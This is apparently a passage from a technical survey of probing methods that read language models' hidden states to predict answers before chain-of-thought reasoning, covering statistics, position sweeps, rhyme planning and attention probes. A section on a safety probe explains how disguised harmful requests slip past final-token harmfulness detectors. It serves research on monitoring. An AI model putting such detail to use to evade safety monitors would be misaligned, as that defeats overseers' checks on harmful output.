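The best evidence for the last token comes from Cox and colleagues, who predicted the model's answer from the colon before its chain of thought. They tested five instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, on four yes-or-no tasks: anachronisms, logical deduction, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions, and each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning. They randomised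 which of the options, A or B, meant yes, and labelled each answer as yes or no instead of by letter, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter a model chose most often.

At each layer, the probe direction was the difference between two averages:

w = mean hidden state for "yes" answers − mean hidden state for "no" answers

A test question's score was the cosine similarity between its hidden state and w. This method has no penalty to tune, so only the layer has to be chosen. The results below are for the best layer.

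| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

These AUROCs measure how well the probes predict the model's own answers, including its wrong ones. Gemma 2 2B answered 77.2% of the anachronism questions correctly. If the two answers were equally common, and so were the two kinds of error, a probe that perfectly tracked the correct answer would predict the model's answer with an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.997, so it also predicted the model's answer when that answer was wrong.

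The highest scores also imply that, by the resampling standard, the models had committed to nearly all their answers on two of the four tasks before writing any reasoning. Cox and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, and all of that randomness comes after the colon. If many questions had produced "yes" in some samples and "no" in others, no probe at the colon could have predicted the sampled answers this well.

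The probes' low scores on logical deduction are harder to explain. Cox and colleagues attribute them to the models working out the answer during the reasoning, since chain of thought helped most on this task. That fits the differences between tasks but not those between models. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction by 24 points, yet its probe was the best of the five. Reasoning did not raise the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, which had the worst probe. Another possibility is that the weaker models' answers varied from sample to sample. If half the questions produce "yes" 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, even a probe that read these rates perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.70. Cox and colleagues sampled one answer per question, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

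They ran a form of forced answering. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. On logical deduction, three of the models changed their answer in 0% to 2% of cases, although their probes scored only about 0.7. A commitment that the probe missed would produce this pattern, but so would a model that says "no" to almost everything, because most of its correct responses would be "no" with or without reasoning. The added text also gives the model more positions at which to compute an answer.

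Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite mismatch on sports questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.956, but 52% of answers changed when the reasoning was removed. The state at the colon may contain features that predict the outcome of the reasoning, such as unfamiliarity with a player's name, before the model has an answer. Cox and colleagues interpret the probe directions as general concepts such as plausibility, not as a stored answer. When they projected the directions onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included words like "impossible".

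Replacing the reasoning with a subtly wrong version flipped 52% to 78% of the anachronism answers, depending on the model, even though these were the most predictable answers.

To test whether the probe direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the hidden state at every generated token. They tried to flip correct answers and compared the results with steering along random directions of equal length at right angles to w. The probe direction was more effective in every model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions had less effect on them. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract for the same work, reports a flip rate of over 50%. The full paper says only that steering often flips answers, and it notes that the flip rate for random directions also levels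 off at around 50%, as it would if steering reduced the model to guessing.

The steering result is weaker evidence than the prediction result. The added vector also acts on the tokens where the model writes its answer, so it may bias the final choice directly without changing any earlier commitment, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the steered reasoning was also flawed. GPT-5-mini classified the steered responses, then reclassified 200 of them as a consistency check. On the first pass, it had labeled 108 of those 200 as containing both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. A direction that a probe can read may also not steer the model at all. When Nwadike and colleagues added their probe directions at all 22 attention heads of their small model, 3 of 256 answers became correct and 7 became wrong.

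The results may not extend to models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and found considerably lower scores on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9. Steering flipped barely more answers than random directions, even on anachronisms. Boppana and colleagues found that single-token linear probes performed near chance across layers and positions in the long reasoning of much larger models.

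### How to read a null result

When a last-token probe scores at chance, the easiest explanation to check is that the sample is too small. With 100 positive and 100 negative test cases, an AUROC has to exceed about 0.567 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A probe whose true AUROC is 0.55 would reach significance only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 410 cases of each kind. Too few training examples have a similar effect. If the test score is still rising as the training set grows from a quarter of the data to all of it, the null result is provisional.

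A positive control tests the rest of the pipeline. The same probe, at the same position and with the same number of examples, should be able to decode something certainly present, such as the subject of the question. Another option is to plant a signal by adding a small vector to the hidden states of all the "yes" cases. The smallest vector that the probe detects gives a rough upper limit on how strong a real signal along that direction could be and still go undetected.

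If the positive control works, the next thing to check is the layer. The researcher can do this by probing every layer and looking at the whole curve. A broad hump across several neighbouring layers is more convincing than one high value between two low ones.

A non-linear code is harder to exclude. A probe with a small hidden layer can read some codes that a linear probe cannot, such as whether two stored bits match. But it can also memorise more, so its gain over the linear probe counts only if its accuracy on the control tasks stays at chance. If the non-linear probe also fails, the last token may still hold the commitment in a code that the probe cannot learn from the available data.

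That leaves two explanations that no last-token probe can distinguish. Either the model has not yet committed, or it has committed and the information is at another position. The rising F1 scores in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* are consistent with both. We can distinguish them by resampling the continuations.

Resampling alone cannot show that a model has already computed its answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 may write 408 in every continuation because the question determines the answer and the model calculates reliably, even if earlier positions store only the question. Forcing an immediate answer helps distinguish these cases, since a model that still has to do the calculation will often get it wrong.

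### Rules for comparing locations

Once the baseline is in place, the comparison with other locations needs rules, and they should be fixed before anyone sees the test results.

1. Every location uses the same questions, labels and splits. The difference between two AUROCs gets its own confidence interval, from a bootstrap that scores both probes on the same resampled questions.
2. No probe sees tokens after the point at which the last-token probe reads. A probe that covers the whole finished reasoning may simply find the sentence where the model states its answer.
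3. If the rival method has access to all layers, so does the last token. Merrill and Srivastava's activation baseline uses only the final layer, while their attention features draw on every layer. If the rival combines layers in one classifier, the last-token probe should get the hidden states of several layers together.
4. Each method gets the same type of classifier where possible, and the same number of settings to try. Fifty settings for a new method and one for the baseline would favour the new method even if the two were equally good.
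5. The researcher chooses the best layer, head or position on validation data, freezes it, and scores it once on the test set.

The controls also have to be run separately for each location. An early token's hidden state may preserve the identity of a name or number much better than the hidden state of a full stop at the end of a sentence, so a probe on the early token has more to memorise.

### The best of 1,024 uninformative heads

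The fifth rule matters most when one method searches many more locations than another. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each head's output and scores all of them on 100 positive and 100 negative cases, and suppose that none of the heads carries any information. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.041. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head is expected to reach

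0.5 + 3.25 × 0.041 ≈ 0.63

The table below shows the same calculation for other numbers of locations, assuming that the locations are independent. If there is no signal anywhere, the best score exceeds the value in the last column only 5% of the time.

| Locations searched | Expected best AUROC | 5% threshold for the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 32 (one position, every layer) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
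| 1,024 (one position, every head) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 32,768 (32 positions, every head) | 0.67 | 0.69 |

So even when no head or layer carries any information, the best head scores about 0.05 higher on average than the best layer. At the single-test threshold of 0.57, about 51 heads would appear significant by chance. More data reduces the problem. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads is expected to reach only 0.54.

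Many real heads respond to the same features of the text, so they are not independent. The effective number of locations is therefore smaller, and the thresholds in the table are somewhat too strict. To get a more accurate threshold, the researcher shuffles the labels among the questions, repeats the whole search, including the choice of layer and penalty, and records the best score. After a thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these scores is the threshold that the best score with the real labels has to exceed.

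A held-out test set is simpler and needs no correction for the search. If the head that scores best on the validation data is uninformative, its expected AUROC on new questions is still 0.5, so the ordinary threshold of 0.57 applies. This approach has less statistical power, because selection on the validation data may favor a head that scored well by chance over an informative one, and the test questions can't be used for training.

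Cox and colleagues did not follow this rule. They report the layer with the highest AUROC on the test questions, but the effect is small. With 500 test questions, evenly divided between "yes" and "no", an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.026. Gemma 2 9B has the most layers of the five models, at 42. Even if these layers were independent and uninformative, the best would be expected to reach only about 0.56, and the lowest score in their results is 0.688.

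## Probe earlier token positions

If a model has stored its answer at an earlier token, a probe on that token should detect it. Testing this takes little extra computation, because one pass over a text produces the hidden states at every position. Deciding which positions correspond across different texts, and what a high probe score at one of them means, is harder.

### Align positions by role

A position sweep selects tokens by their role, such as the last token of the subject's name, the last token of the instruction, the full stop after a sentence or the last token of the answer. If it selected them by index instead, each probe would be trained on a mix of roles, because token 40 may be a name in one text and a comma in the next.

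Tokens with the same role can have different indices in different models. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) gave rhyming couplets to three families of open models. When a first line ends in "fright" followed by a comma and a line break, Qwen3 and Llama 3 encode the comma and line break as one token, while Gemma 3 encodes them as two. Comparing the models one token before the line break would therefore compare "fright" in Qwen3 and Llama 3 with the comma in Gemma 3.

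The sweep then has five steps:

1. List the roles before looking at any scores, and include one that comes before the relevant information.
2. Find the token for each role in every text. If the role covers several tokens, take the last.
3. Keep only the texts in which every role occurs, so that all positions have the same test questions.
4. Train a separate probe for each role and layer. Then apply the last-token probe, without retraining, at every role.
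5. Choose the role and layer on validation data, as in any other search.

The early role in the first step is a negative control. A probe placed before the question cannot detect a decision about the question, so if it scores above chance, something else in the texts predicts the label.

The sweep also enlarges the search to 320 locations, one for each combination of ten roles and 32 layers. With 100 test cases of each kind, the best of 320 uninformative locations can reach an AUROC of about 0.62 by chance.

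### Retrain the probe or move it

The separate probes show where a property is readable. The frozen probe, which is the last-token probe applied elsewhere without retraining, shows where the hidden states encode the property in the same form as at the last token. Its raw scores can be very misleading, because hidden states at different roles have different averages. If μ is the average hidden state at some role, the probe's score before the sigmoid is

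w·h + b = w·(h − μ) + (w·μ + b)

The first term varies from text to text, while the second is the same for every text at that role. Training fits b to the last token only.

Suppose the "yes" and "no" cases score +2 and −2 at the last token, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At an earlier role, the second term is 5 higher, so the cases score +7 and +3. Their probabilities are then 0.999 and 0.95, and the probe fires on all of them. Its AUROC is still perfect because it ranks every "yes" above every "no". But a researcher who only counted how often the probe fired would think that every text contained the property.

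A frozen probe can also miss information that a retrained probe would find, because the earlier token may encode the property along a different direction. The frozen probe may then score at chance. The direction w may also correspond to something else at that position. For example, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at the end of a prompt might respond to any violent word in the middle of it.

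The frozen probe needs a separate AUROC for each role, computed from positive and negative texts at the same kind of position. If its AUROC is at chance but it often labels texts positive, the offset is the likely cause of those labels. If only the retrained probe ranks positive texts above negative ones well, either the earlier token encodes the property in another form or the retrained probe has found a cue such as the topic of the text.

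### Answer tokens and entities

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) showed in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the choice of token can matter a lot. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model's response to a question was correct. Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the question or of the response. Orgad and colleagues also probed the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They define these as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the response is correct, and they used a language model to find them.

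They tested four models on ten datasets. The AUROCs below are for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test for gender bias (Winobias) and mathematics.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Exact answer | End of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B, Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
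| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

In probes of every layer and token, the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the response went on, peaked at the exact answer, and partly recovered at the end. A probe on only the last token of a long response would have missed much of it.

These results do not reveal a hidden commitment, though, because the model has already written its answer by the exact answer token. A probe there can identify the answer from the token itself, so some of the gain may come from learning which answers are often wrong. The probes also failed to transfer between tasks that need different skills, so the signal may well differ from task to task.

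Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained one probe to run on every token as a model generates text. It predicts whether the token belongs to a made-up entity, such as a false name, date or citation. To label the entities, they had Claude 4 Sonnet check each one with a web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

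An entity often has several tokens, and the false part may be only one of them, such as the last digits of a year. Obeso and colleagues therefore score an entity by its highest-scoring token and train with a mixture of two errors:

loss = (1 − ω) × error on each token + ω × error on the highest score in each entity

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first every token in a false entity counts as a positive example, and by the end only the highest score in each entity matters. On long responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several responses and measures how much their meanings differ. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90, but this changes the hidden states, so the higher score is not evidence about the original model.

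A probe trained on tokens throughout a text has less of an offset problem than one trained at a single position. Obeso and colleagues also take the maximum over both true and false entities, so a probe that gave every entity a high score at some token would have an AUROC of 0.5. But their probe scores what the model is writing at that moment, so their results don't show whether an early token can reveal a later decision.

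### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

A last-token probe may also disagree with an earlier one because the two tokens encode different properties. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found such a difference in three chat models between the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it.

Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to separate. Zhao and colleagues used the exceptions. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful instructions and of accepted harmless ones, and scored other instructions by which average they were closer to:

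s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless)

They then computed the average score for harmful instructions the model had accepted and for harmless ones it had refused. At the last instruction token, both averages mostly fell on the side that matched the instructions' harmfulness. At the last formatting token, they fell on the side that matched the model's response, although in Llama 2 only in the later layers. Because these are averages, they do not show how reliably the score could classify a single instruction.

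A steering experiment supports the distinction. Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions, such as one asking how to "kill the lights", and appended a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction, extracted at the last instruction token, pushed them towards "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction, extracted at the last formatting token, tended to leave the answer at "No".

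For refusal, then, the last token of the prompt looks like the right place to probe. The earlier token encodes an assessment of whether the request is harmful, and the model's decision does not always follow that assessment. Interpreting a stronger harmfulness signal at the earlier token as an early commitment to refuse would be wrong for every harmful request that the model accepts.

The formatting tokens also seem to contribute to the decision. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. But the models still refused most requests, and the unfamiliar format may have caused some of the drop.

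### A safety probe that fires on every prompt

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) applied a frozen probe at different token positions along the prompt to find out why the probe failed. For each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, he used a probe trained to separate harmful from benign prompts at the final prompt token. Such a probe can trigger a refusal before the model writes anything. He tested each probe on plain harmful requests, disguised versions of the same requests, and XSTest, a set of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones.

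| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Disguised requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Benign XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the disguised requests, but it would also raise the false alarms in the last row.

Doda first checked whether the probe was too narrow. It reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it, and he widened this to as many as 1,024. Detection of disguised requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, stayed almost level in Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo. He also measured how much of the average difference between benign prompts and missed requests lies in the 64 dimensions the probe uses. They held between 2.4% and 3.5% of its squared length, compared with the 1.6% (64/4,096) expected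 for a random direction in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the probe discards almost all of this difference.

Doda then ran the same probe over the earlier tokens. Exact token matching located the original request in only 279 of the missed prompts (35% to 55%, depending on the model), and the probe fired on the request in all 279. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the final token averaged 0.174. He concludes that the probe can detect evidence of harm at the request but no longer can at the final token.

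The results on benign prompts undermine this conclusion. When Doda took the maximum over all positions, the probe flagged 100% of the disguised requests and 100% of the XSTest prompts. In Llama, the highest score in each benign prompt also averaged 0.998. A score that high in a harmful request is therefore unremarkable, and an offset between the final token and the other positions would produce it.

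The relevant quantity is a ratio:

P(probe fires somewhere in a harmful span) / P(probe fires somewhere in a matched benign span)

Doda's results put the numerator at about 1. He did not score matched benign spans, but the corresponding probability for whole benign prompts is also 1. Using that as the denominator gives a ratio of about 1, which is no evidence. The true ratio could be higher, because a span has fewer tokens than a prompt and the probe therefore has fewer chances to fire. If a probe has an independent 5% chance of firing on each benign token, it fires at least once in 54% of 15-token spans and 95% of 60-token prompts. A fair test would put a benign request of the same length at the same point in the same surrounding text and compare the two sets of maximum scores.

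Doda accepts that high scores at single tokens are unreliable, and he models the whole sequence instead. He compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful and one to benign training prompts. Each describes a prompt as a sequence that switches between two unobserved regimes. For a prompt of T tokens z, the score is

(1/T) × [ log P(z | harmful model) − log P(z | benign model) ]

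This score caught 236 of the 250 disguised requests that the final-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo, or 90% to 95% in each model. It also reduced the false alarm rate on XSTest to between 6.0% and 15.0%. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts, not the disguised ones.

That is much better evidence than the maximum, but the tests contain no benign requests disguised in the same way. The sequence model may be reacting to the disguise, which makes a prompt unlike ordinary benign text whether or not it contains anything harmful. Doda presents the model as a diagnostic and does not propose it as a safeguard.

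His labels also describe the content of the prompt, not the model's response. If the final token mainly encodes whether the model will refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found, a low score on a disguised request may correctly reflect that the model is about to comply. The probe would then have failed to detect harmful requests but tracked the model's decision quite well. Testing this would require labels for whether the model complied.

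### Where does a model plan a rhyme?

Rhyming couplets have become the standard test for plans at early positions, because the first line fixes the sound of the second rhyme several tokens before the model writes it. Researchers have disagreed about where a model represents the coming rhyme.

The dispute began with *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to break the model's internal computation into many sparse features. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main example, in which the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features,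 the model ended the line with words such as "habit" much more often, and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds that these interventions worked only at the line break. Injecting a new rhyme word succeeded in 70% of 25 poems. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, because its weights are private.

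Jacopin therefore tried to replicate the finding in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He suppressed the features for the natural rhyme, injected a feature for another word at each position in turn, and measured the probability of that word. In one Gemma example, the probability of "around" was about 5 in 100 million when he injected the feature at any position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. The first version of the paper called this position the planning site and presented the result as a replication.

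In July 2026 he published a correction. The effective position in his models is the final token of the prompt, whereas Anthropic's was the line break. He writes that in later experiments the line break had no causal effect in either model, but he has not yet reported the data. He now claims to have replicated only the sharp dependence on one position.

Even this narrower claim is weak evidence of planning. Jacopin measured the probability of the next word, which the model predicts at the final prompt token. He also selected features whose output vectors resemble the embeddings of particular words. Injecting such a feature at the final token comes close to adding the word directly to the output, so a spike would probably appear there even in a model that planned nothing. The effect was also rare. In Gemma, the highest probability fell at the final token for 95 of 136 combinations of prompt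 and injected word, but it reached 0.1 in only 9 of the 136 and stayed below one in a million in 98.

The correction also reports that an exploratory analysis had fed the transcoder hidden states from after the feedforward block instead of before it. Rerunning the analysis with the correct input showed that the reported activations were spurious. Jacopin identified the right input by checking which one allowed the transcoder to reconstruct the block's output, and he states that none of his causal results depend on the faulty analysis. A similar error can occur with a probe if a researcher trains it at one point within a layer and applies it at another.

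### Is the plan invisible in the residual stream?

Jacopin also claims that six residual-stream methods cannot detect the plan and that only steering with transcoder features works, though the corrected version limits this to the methods he tested. Several of the six themselves inject transcoder features. All six were attempts to change the next word, and none involved training a classifier to read the rhyme from hidden states, so the result doesn't show whether a probe could read it.

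The six methods also had to meet a strict standard, because an attempt counted only if one particular word became the most probable next word. In an appendix, Jacopin calls this the wrong measure and notes that the six methods, unlike his successful one, did not first suppress the natural rhyme. The failure of activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with the one from another run, is especially hard to interpret. Replacing the final token's hidden state at the last layer would reproduce the other prompt's next word exactly, so the complete lack of success must come from the choice of layers or from prompts that did not lead to the target word.

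Maar and colleagues found that a simple residual-stream method shifts rhymes. They took the difference between the average hidden states of lines from two rhyme families, such as "-ain" and "-ick", multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. In most of them, the steered model ended on a word from the new rhyme family about as often as the unsteered model ended on one from the natural family. They counted any word in the family as a success, which is easier than producing one specific word.

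They also tested whether steering changes the middle of the second line. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. The only remaining clue to the rhyme was the rest of the second line. The models still produced a word from the target rhyme family at close to the rate for unsteered lines, so the rhyme must have influenced earlier words too.

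This does not show that the model stores a plan at the last word. Changing the hidden state of "pain" towards that of "sick" in a low layer is much like changing the word itself, and the model could attend back to that word when it generates the rhyme. A rhyme family is also not a commitment to a particular answer, since a line ending in "fright" can rhyme with either "night" or "light".

### Readable at the line break, but rarely used

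The line break is a better test because the line-break token has no sound. Ma and Rui trained separate linear probes for each position and layer on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. The probes had to predict the rhyme word that the model would write, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text. These probes did no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than guessing from word frequencies.

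In the largest model of each family, the rhyme was readable at the last word of the first line and at the line break, but much less readable at the tokens of the second line. These models evidently do not copy the rhyme in full to every token of the second line. A probe applied only to the latest token as that line is written would therefore miss much of the signal available earlier.

The accuracy advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the first token of the second line grew with model size, from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. Each figure is the largest difference at any layer. With 200 test couplets, such a difference has a standard error of up to 0.05, and the largest of a few dozen independent differences would average about 0.10 even if no layer had a real difference. Choosing the layer with the largest difference could therefore account for most of the 0.11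 in the smallest model, but not most of the 0.38 in the largest.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They replaced the hidden states at one position, across all layers, with those from a line that ends in a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
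|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relies on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, and the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. The peak's 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

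Both groups traced the effect to a few attention heads. In Gemma 3 27B, no single head made a measurable difference, but five heads that transfer information from the last word to the line break together recovered about 90% of the full effect. In four couplets from Gemma 2 9B, two heads that attend from later positions to the last word and the line break accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

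In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the probes succeed at the line break, but patching there has almost no effect. The line break may hold a copy of the rhyme that no later computation uses, simply because its heads attend to the last word. A position sweep alone would have made all three large models appear to have the same kind of early plan. The patching results also fit Jacopin's corrected account of small models. In Llama models with 1 billion parameters, patching the line break changed 2% of rhymes.

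Size alone does not explain why some models use the line break, since Llama 3.1 70B is far larger than Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma's architecture or its training.

### Early and irrevocable?

Jacopin generalizes from his experiments to a pattern he calls "prolepsis", in which a model commits in its early layers, attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it. His evidence for a head that sustains the commitment is from a single prompt, where one layer 21 head in Gemma had its attention to the rhyme position fall from 0.316 to 0.270 during the intervention.

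To test whether a commitment can be reversed, Jacopin injected the feature for "around" and then added a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and that of "back" stayed negligible. But he kept injecting "around" in every layer from 22 to 25, so the feature for "back" was competing with a signal that was continually renewed. He also notes that the head in layer 21 did not respond to the contradictory feature, but it could not have, because layer 21 is computed before layer 23.

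His other test concerns factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. He replaced the hidden states at the subject of a factual prompt with those from a prompt about a different subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions in the lowest four layers and none of 596 in the highest four. He concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. A simpler explanation is that attention heads had already copied what they needed to the final token, so changes at the subject no longer mattered. The result would then show when the information leaves the subject's position, and the prediction could still change at the final token after that.

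Jacopin also proposed that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhyme words appeared at layer 14 and persisted to the output, while in Llama 3.2 1B they faded before the last layer. The two models differ in training data and design as well as depth, and he now describes the threshold as a hypothesis.

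## Train a probe that pools over positions with attention

A position sweep works when the commitment is at the same structural point in every text, such as the line break in a couplet. In a long chain of thought, it may be in the third sentence of one trace and the fortieth of another. Researchers therefore train probes that read the hidden states of all tokens so far and learn how much weight to give each one.

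*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version, which has two learned vectors. Later papers usually call it an attention probe because it uses the arithmetic of an attention head.

### The algorithm

The two vectors are a query q and a value vector v. Given the hidden states h(1) to h(T) at one layer, the probe works in four steps:

1. Score every token: s(i) = q·h(i)
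2. Turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one: α(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)
3. Give every token a value, v·h(i), and add up the weighted values: z = Σ α(i) (v·h(i))
4. Classify: p = sigmoid(z + b)

If there are several possible answers, v becomes a matrix with one column per answer. Training adjusts q, v and b together. If a hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, the yes-or-no version has 8,193 parameters, about twice as many as a linear probe.

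The weights α(i) come from the probe, not from the model's own attention. An attention head computes a new query at every position, while the probe applies one fixed query to every text. A token can receive 90% of the probe's weight even if no head in the model attends to it. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 ways to pool hidden states, includes one method that uses the model's attention, weighting each token by the average attention it receives from the heads in a layer. Those weights can differ completely from a trained probe's.

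An attention probe is equivalent to mean pooling if q is zero, because every token then gets the same weight, and to a last-token probe if all the weight falls on the final token. It could therefore match either of them on the training data, but training doesn't always find such a solution, and one that fits the training data better may do worse on new texts.

Maximum pooling takes the highest value among the tokens. The term can also mean taking the maximum of each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state separately across tokens, then training a probe on the resulting vector. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this second method worked poorly on hidden states, whose individual coordinates probably have no special meaning.

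### A five-token example

Suppose a text has five tokens with scores (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) and values (0, 0, 2, 0, 0), and b is zero. The weight on the third token is e³ / (e³ + 4), or about 0.83, and each of the others gets 0.04.

| Pooling method | Pooled logit | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.83 × 2 ≈ 1.67 | 0.84 |
| Mean | 2 / 5 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Last token | 0 | 0.50 |

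Maximum pooling looks best here only because the other values are exactly zero. Suppose instead that the text has 400 tokens and every value also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The task is to detect whether the third token carries the extra 2. The largest of 400 purely random values averages about 3, so the maximum usually comes from the noise. This is one reason Doda's safety probe fired somewhere in every benign prompt.

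Mean pooling also does badly, with an AUROC of 0.53, because averaging shrinks the signal to 2/400. The attention probe reaches 0.84 with the same scores as before, even though the third token's weight has fallen to 0.05. That token's score would have to rise from 3 to 7.6 to restore its original weight of 0.83. So a query that puts most of its weight on one token in a short text may spread it over many tokens in a long one.

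### Heads, position terms and prefixes

EleutherAI extended the probe to allow several heads, each with its own query and values, and to sum their outputs. Two heads can pick out different tokens, whereas a single head has to use the same weights for all the evidence in a text. In *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in image models, their probe with several queries consistently outperformed linear probes and the queries produced complementary attention maps.

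EleutherAI also added a position term to each head's score:

s(i) = q·h(i) + m × i

The slope m is learned. At m = 0.1, a token 50 places before the end gets less than 1% of the last token's weight if their content scores are equal. As m grows, the head approaches a last-token probe. The term helps when recent tokens matter more, but it also makes a correlation between position and label easier for the probe to exploit.

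The probe has to work on unfinished text to track an answer through a chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues cut each training trace at a random point and trained their probe to predict the model's final answer from the part before the cut. A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to rely on the sentence that states the answer.

Running the trained probe at every token is cheap, because earlier hidden states never change. It only needs two running sums:

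N(t) = N(t−1) + e^s(t) × (v·h(t))

D(t) = D(t−1) + e^s(t)

z(t) = N(t) / D(t)

A confident prediction at token 400 means that the first 400 tokens together reveal the answer. The hidden state at token 400 may contribute nothing to the prediction.

### A window of recent sentences

Pooling over the whole prefix mixes early reasoning with late reasoning. To avoid this, Scalena and colleagues restricted their probe to a window. At the end of sentence i, the probe takes the hidden state of that sentence's last token and pools it with the corresponding states of the preceding sentences in the window. It then places the pooled vector c(i) next to a separate transformation of the current state and classifies both:

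output = softmax( W₃ × ReLU[ c(i), W₂ h(i) ] )

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which gives the probe a nonlinear hidden layer. Its success therefore does not quite support Scalena and colleagues' claim that the stages of answer formation are linearly decodable.

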